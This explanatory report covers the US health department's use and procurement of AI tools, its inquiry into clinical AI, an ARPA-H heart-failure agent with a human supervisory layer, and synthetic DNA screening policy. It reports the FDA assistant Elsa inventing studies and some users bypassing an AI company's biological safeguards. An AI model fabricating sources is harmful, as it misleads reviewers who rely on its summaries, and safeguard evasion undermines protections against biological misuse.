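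In December HHS added Claude, made by Anthropic, which had offered its services to federal agencies for $1 a year. O'Neill encouraged staff to use either tool or to "ask both and compare the responses", according to FedManager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy as FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools*. Comparing the responses can expose mistakes, though both chatbots may make the same one.

The inventory includes a few examples of how staff use such tools. The CDC tested OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report, and an internal study rated 94% of the results successful and high-quality. The Office for Civil Rights used ChatGPT to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings. The office cited "staffing shortages" as the reason, in a year when HHS set out to cut thousands of jobs.

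Since June 2025, the FDA has had its own AI assistant, Elsa, which helps employees read, write and summarize documents, including material used in drug reviews. CNN reported in July 2025 that current and former FDA staff said Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Commissioner Marty Makary replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using the tool was voluntary. The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do. It is not clear from the staff accounts how often this happened or whether it affected any FDA decision. Reviewers who check every reference will catch invented studies, but checking takes up some of the time Elsa saves.

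Two other episodes have raised suspicions of misuse. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report on children's health, published in May 2025 by a commission that Kennedy led, cited studies that do not exist. Traces of ChatGPT in some references suggest that AI produced them, but officials did not confirm this. HHS's inventory lists two tools from the software company Palantir that flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programs, though it is not established that anyone has lost a grant because of a flag alone.

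### Buying more advanced AI

In June 2026 HHS began planning a test of advanced AI for its "power users", the employees who need more than basic chat and summaries. Nextgov's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026) described a short, fixed-price pilot with unlimited use for up to 1,000 people and an option to expand to 10,000. The formal request for proposals followed later that month, with a deadline of July 2. According to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026), HHS planned to run pilots with several vendors at once and to develop a common unit for comparing how much AI each group used.

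This is a sensible way to prepare for a large purchase. Before signing a long contract, HHS would learn which work benefits from AI agents and which security controls those agents need.

HHS's next step, announced on October 19, 2026, fits less well with the strategy. The department planned to give Anthropic a temporary sole-source contract to keep Claude available until it could hold an open competition. The government's discounted deal with the company was due to end on October 31. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), called the plan a questionable use of such contracts and an apparent admission of dependence on one vendor.

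Her criticism is persuasive. A short extension can be reasonable if it prevents disruption, but HHS had already given its staff ChatGPT for much of the same work. It had also promised in the strategy to use contracts that avoid dependence on a single vendor. The FDA had shown earlier in the year that a switch was possible. It began moving Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini after the Trump administration, in a dispute over military uses of Claude, ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

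On October 27 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Agencies pay for the amount of text the models process, so heavy use will cost HHS far more than it did under the $1 offer.

### The inquiry into clinical AI

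The December strategy deferred most questions about AI in hospitals and clinics. HHS raised them two weeks later in a request for information (RFI), a formal call for public comment that creates no rule. The notice, published in the Federal Register (2025), set a comment deadline of February 23, 2026.

HHS posed ten questions. It asked which of its rules it should change, and wanted commenters to cite the exact provisions. It asked who should be liable when software that is not a medical device contributes to harm, and how to test such software before and after its introduction. It also asked where AI had fallen short of expectations, who in a hospital decides whether to adopt it, and what worries patients. Finally, it asked which research and partnerships would bring useful tools into care sooner.

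The department was most outspoken about reimbursement. It criticized "fee-for-service" payment, in which an insurer pays separately for each visit, test or procedure. If an AI tool keeps a patient with heart failure out of the hospital, the insurer saves money, but the hospital loses the income from the stay and may receive nothing for running the tool. An insurer responsible for the patient's costs over many years has a stronger reason to pay for such a tool. HHS also conceded that covering new technology rarely reduces total spending, which makes it less certain that AI will lower costs.

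HHS reported more than 7,000 comments, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*. Other counts put the number of submissions at roughly 450 to 500, so the larger figure does not reliably show how many people and organizations took part.

### What HHS heard

HHS presented the results at an online event on June 25, 2026. Arman Sharma, the Deputy Chief AI Officer, named three needs, which Olsen (2026) also reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*. Commenters wanted HHS's divisions to coordinate their policies and make clear whom to approach. They also wanted practical help with introducing and governing AI, since even a good tool can fail if it does not fit the way a clinic works, and better ways to evaluate AI tools.

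According to the event transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), Thomas Keane, who heads the health IT office, named reimbursement as one of the department's three levers but said the event would cover only the other two. This was a serious omission, because whether a hospital or clinic adopts a tool often depends on payment.

The speakers described a prize competition for AI that helps people care for someone at home. The Administration for Community Living, the division for older people and people with disabilities, was running it. Rick Abramson of the FDA promised oversight in proportion to risk and said the agency would publish ideas for comment "in very short order". Mark Atalla, a deputy to Keane, cited a study in which an AI-led program for people at risk of diabetes did no worse than one led by human coaches. The result is encouraging for AI coaching but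 is weak support for letting AI diagnose patients or prescribe drugs.

### ADVOCATE, an AI agent for heart failure

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research for HHS, has a program called ADVOCATE that aims to develop an AI agent able to diagnose and prescribe. The program's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants the agent to do everything a clinician can do over the phone, including booking appointments, advising on diet and changing medications. Warraich pointed out that almost half of US counties have no cardiologist.

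The program funds three kinds of work. Some teams build the agent itself, which draws on the patient's health record and on data from wearable devices. Others build a "supervisory layer" that helps humans oversee the agent once it is in use. Health systems help develop the technology, then test it on their patients in randomized trials.

A patient's weight might rise by several pounds in two days, a common sign that fluid is building up. The agent could ask about breathlessness, check recent blood tests and raise the dose of a drug that removes fluid. If the patient's kidney function has been falling, the supervisory layer could detect this and alert a clinician before the higher dose causes harm. In a trial, researchers would randomly assign patients to the agent or their usual care, and could then compare deaths and hospital stays in the two groups.

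Few AI devices on the market have gone through a trial of this kind, so ADVOCATE sets a much higher standard than the FDA usually requires. But a supervisor that relies on the same data or a similar model may miss the same errors the agent does. Health systems with the staff to help develop an agent may also differ greatly from clinics in counties without a cardiologist, where a clinician may not be free to answer an alert.

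### Who should test clinical AI

A hospital choosing an ordinary AI product cannot wait for a trial on this scale, and many hospitals lack the experts to run their own tests. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, proposed private testing through a network of laboratories that would check models for buyers. Biden administration officials took part in the coalition's work.

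In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that large companies could end up judging their smaller competitors. Politico reported in October 2025 that O'Neill had distanced HHS from the coalition and said the group did not speak for the department. The coalition says that its work is voluntary and that its members include start-ups.

A company that helps write a test has a conflict of interest, because it can favor its own product. But HHS has not rejected private testing. In the RFI, it asked how it could best support private accreditation, certification and "industry-driven testing". It could reduce the conflict by requiring testers to disclose their funders and publish their methods, or by paying independent researchers to do the testing. At the June event, officials acknowledged the demand for evaluation but did not say who would meet it.

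### Since June 2026

In October, HHS dropped the AI disclosure rules for health record vendors in HTI-5, even though it had reported four months earlier that the health sector wanted help judging AI tools.

HIT Consultant (2026) reported that in March 2026 HHS moved the Chief AI Officer from the health IT office to the office of the Chief Information Officer, and that the health IT office went back to its old name, ONC. HHS says the Chief AI Officer is now in charge of "responsible, trustworthy artificial intelligence". Minor stepped down as Chief Information Officer in July and stayed on as an adviser.

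David Hong, a specialist in privacy and compliance, became acting Chief Information Officer after Clark Minor left, according to *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* (Jamison, 2026). He therefore heads the office responsible for AI across the department, though it is unclear who has served as Chief AI Officer since then. Earlier in the year, acting officials held six of the office's eight senior positions.

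In June, President Trump nominated Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, as Deputy Secretary (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Nominates Chris Klomp as HHS Deputy Secretary*). The Deputy Secretary leads the AI Governance Board. In September, the FDA created the position of deputy commissioner for technology and AI and appointed Jared Seehafer to it (Edwards, 2026, *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*).

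## HHS and AI-enabled biological risk, 2010 to 2026

HHS also helps defend the country against epidemics and biological attacks. Its policy on synthetic DNA dates from 2010, more than a decade before its first AI strategy, and concern about AI has since become one of the main arguments for tightening it. Companies make DNA and RNA to order, and laboratories use them in work such as drug development and crop research. In synthesis screening, the company checks both the order and the customer for signs of danger before shipping.

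### The worry and the doubts

AI could add to biological danger in two ways. A chatbot could help someone plan work they have no training for. A biological design tool, a model trained on genetic or protein data, could propose a harmful agent that does not exist in nature. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, estimates that about 30,000 people can already assemble a pandemic virus from scratch, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The fear is that AI will make this group much larger. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, wrote in June 2026 that AI now beats many PhD virologists on questions about laboratory skills.

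Answering questions about biology is different from doing the laboratory work, and an AI-generated design is only a prediction. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test the agent before anyone knows whether it works. It also notes that some people in the field play down what current AI can do in biology. Known incidents do not settle that question. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, but it described them as working scientists and did not allege that they meant harm.

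Synthesis screening is useful even if AI adds little to biological risk, because a supplier can check an order whether a person or a model designed the sequence. But AI does make screening harder to do well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that current screening software may not recognize some newly designed sequences, so the software needs regular testing and updates.

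### HHS's guidance of 2010 and 2023

Researchers built poliovirus chemically in 2002, and by the middle of that decade, before the government acted, private developers had written screening software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). HHS published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in 2009 and issued the final guidance in 2010. The final guidance asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs, the paired units of the molecule, that were unique to pathogens and toxins already under federal control.

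ASPR, the HHS division for health emergencies, revised this advice in October 2023 in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The revision covered both types of nucleic acid, DNA and RNA, in single- and double-stranded form. ASPR lowered the screening length to 50 nucleotides, the units that make up the chain, and widened the definition of a "sequence of concern" to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if the organism it comes from is not on a government list. Suppliers were to adopt the wider definition as soon as practical.

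The new advice also applies to laboratories and equipment makers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. A laboratory that passes a sequence of concern to a colleague elsewhere should verify that the recipient is legitimate and record the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the laboratory, should know their customers and have the equipment identify sequences of concern before printing them.

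The guidance was voluntary. It gave companies that chose to screen a shared standard, but a supplier that ignored it saved the cost of screening. Many of the larger companies screened anyway through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common protocol for checking orders and customers.

### The White House takes over

The first attempt to give screening some force came out of AI policy. President Biden's 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to act on synthetic DNA. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024, and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Under the framework, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers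 that screened. Suppliers would vouch for their own compliance.

According to a Rutgers University notice to researchers, the framework was due to take effect in late April 2025. About a week later, on May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening.

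The deadline passed in August 2025, and no replacement appeared for another 15 months, even though the policy's supporters kept citing the speed of AI. In the meantime, laboratories and suppliers had a framework that the White House had marked for replacement, and ASPR said on its website only that it would update the page when the new version was ready. OSTP had planned to widen the framework's definition of a sequence of concern beyond regulated agents in October 2026, but that date also passed before the replacement was out.

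### The July 2026 research policy

Executive Order 14292 also led to new limits on research itself. OSTP approved the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means giving a pathogen more dangerous properties, and for "international research of concern". Researchers, institutions and funders must each attest that a project falls outside these categories before it receives money or starts work, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. An independent body will review research that may be dangerous. Work on vaccines and treatments against bioterrorism remains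 allowed.

The policy restricts computational work much less. The Congressional Research Service explains that purely computational research, such as training a model to predict how changes to a protein affect its function, can still receive federal funding, even if the model could be used to design new biological agents. The exception is research involving an "entity of concern", such as one from a country of concern. The ban applies once a team plans to use its predictions to create or modify an actual agent and the result would count as dangerous gain-of-function. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government would also monitor the technology.

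Drawing the line here is defensible, since most biological modeling is harmless and much of it is medically useful. But it makes oversight depend more on the step where a design becomes physical material.

Scientists were divided about the rest of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other specialists warned that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), which gave mid-November as the starting date.

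### The November 2026 screening policy

The White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. Like the 2024 framework, it works through federal research funding, but a supplier's own attestation of compliance is no longer enough.

| Policy | Whom it addresses | What suppliers look for | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Suppliers of double-stranded DNA | Stretches of 200 base pairs or more, unique to regulated agents | Nothing (voluntary) |
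| ASPR revision, 2023 | Suppliers, resellers, customers and equipment makers | DNA and RNA from 50 nucleotides, including unregulated agents | Nothing (voluntary) |
| White House framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life sciences money | Regulated agents, with a wider definition planned for October 2026 | Funding condition, with self-attestation by suppliers |
| National policy, November 2026 | The same buyers and their certified suppliers | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more, checked against NIST's list | Funding condition, with testing by NIST and penalties |

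The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main steps. In 2028, for example, a university laboratory with an NIH grant might order the gene for a glowing jellyfish protein, which researchers commonly use to make cells visible under a microscope.

The laboratory must choose a company from the official list of "Adherent Suppliers". The company sends the order to a NIST-verified screener, which compares the sequence with NIST's list of sequences of concern and finds no match. The company also verifies the customer and, with nothing to report, ships the gene. It keeps its screening records, including its exchanges with the customer, for at least eight years.

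A second laboratory, working on a vaccine, orders part of a gene from a regulated virus. This time the screener flags the order and reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier investigates the order and makes its own report if it cannot resolve the concern. Some flagged orders will be for legitimate research, and the length of the delay will depend on timelines and procedures that NIST still has to set.

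If the laboratory prints its own DNA, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. The 2024 framework had covered the sale of these machines but not each job run on them.

A laboratory that buys elsewhere risks losing its grant immediately, and the recipient can be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. Compliance is also tied to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Wang (王, 2026) writes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, that Esvelt expects much extra work for university biosafety officers.

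### What remains for HHS

HHS wrote the country's first two screening policies, but NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is now responsible for most of the technical work. It writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences, verifies the screeners and stages mock attacks to test them. The White House's OSTP led the policy's development.

HHS and the Department of Agriculture are responsible for maintaining the public list of Adherent Suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. A supplier missing from the list cannot sell synthetic DNA for federally funded research. To qualify, a supplier must use a verified screener, so HHS cannot fill the list until NIST has verified some screeners. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts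 there will be enough money for the amount of work due in a short time.

ASPR's 2023 guidance remains HHS's advice to all suppliers, including those that sell only to private customers. The new policy will supersede the relevant parts of the guidance once it is fully in force.

NIH matters because many of the laboratories that the policy covers depend on its grants, and they will encounter the rule mainly as a condition of that funding. NIH already has a similar role in the July policy, which it announced to researchers itself.

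ASPR also contains the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop emergency vaccines, drugs and tests that offer little commercial profit. In August 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. HHS allowed some late-stage contracts to finish and promised to invest in other vaccine technologies.

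Although unrelated to AI, the decision affects how well the country could respond if screening failed. Scientists can redesign an mRNA vaccine within days of learning a new pathogen's genetic sequence, but testing and production take months. There might be no existing vaccine against an agent designed with AI's help, so developing one quickly would be important. HHS has not shown that its preferred alternatives would be as fast.

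In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat screening as one part of a much longer chain of defenses, from prevention and detection to response and recovery. Gronvall supports screening but wants more spending on vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the administration as reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts to the departments involved.

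### Should screening be law?

The November policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The White House wants agencies to carry it out in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it included no means of enforcing this. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will apply one procedure to every customer. Some probably will, because running two systems is inconvenient, but a company with no federally funded customers has little reason to screen orders.

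The best argument for a law is that the November policy is strictest with federal grantees, who were already fairly easy to supervise because they work under institutional oversight and have a grant to lose. A law could also last longer than the policy, which requires a review at least every four years and which a future president can change sooner.

Many suppliers want a law requiring screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported that on June 3, 2026, researchers, former officials and technology executives published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI,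 Nobel laureates, and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists reasons for caution: gridlock in Congress, rules that fail to keep up with the technology, and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Large suppliers that already screen would find a new law cheaper to obey than small rivals would. AEI argues instead that uniform standards help prevent capture. The risk of capture depends largely on who writes the tests. If NIST runs them the same way for everyone, an established company has less room to turn its own methods into the legal standard.

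A law would not bind suppliers that operate entirely abroad either. Hopkins suggests that it could still lead many of them to screen, because they would have to do so to keep their US customers.

Some supporters have doubts about screening itself. Monrad and colleagues (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, which funds this field, and their goal is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they called the November policy a big step, but wrote that advances in technology could make screening less robust than they had hoped, in which case they might give it a lower priority. That possibility is a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute and let an agency update them.

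The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey, was the first bill to propose mandatory standards for gene synthesis, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Five Republicans and five Democrats later urged the White House to require screening. The main bills now are S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, both bipartisan. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier, reseller and equipment maker that sells to US or foreign customers. Under this plan, the Commerce Department, not HHS, would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

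Even with mandatory screening, AI developers would still largely set their own policies on biological risk. The November policy places its duties on suppliers and customers, not on the companies that build biological design tools or chatbots. OpenAI published its own framework for biological and other severe risks in May 2026, and Anthropic proposed in June that developers be required to test their models for such risks and answer to a government agency. Among other bills in Congress, S. 3952 includes measures against the use of AI to develop biological and chemical threats, and S. 4363 would require the next national biodefense assessment to examine the risks of engineering biology.

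The case for a law is stronger than the case for relying on grants and goodwill, provided Congress also pays for NIST's testing. Neither of the two main screening bills had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
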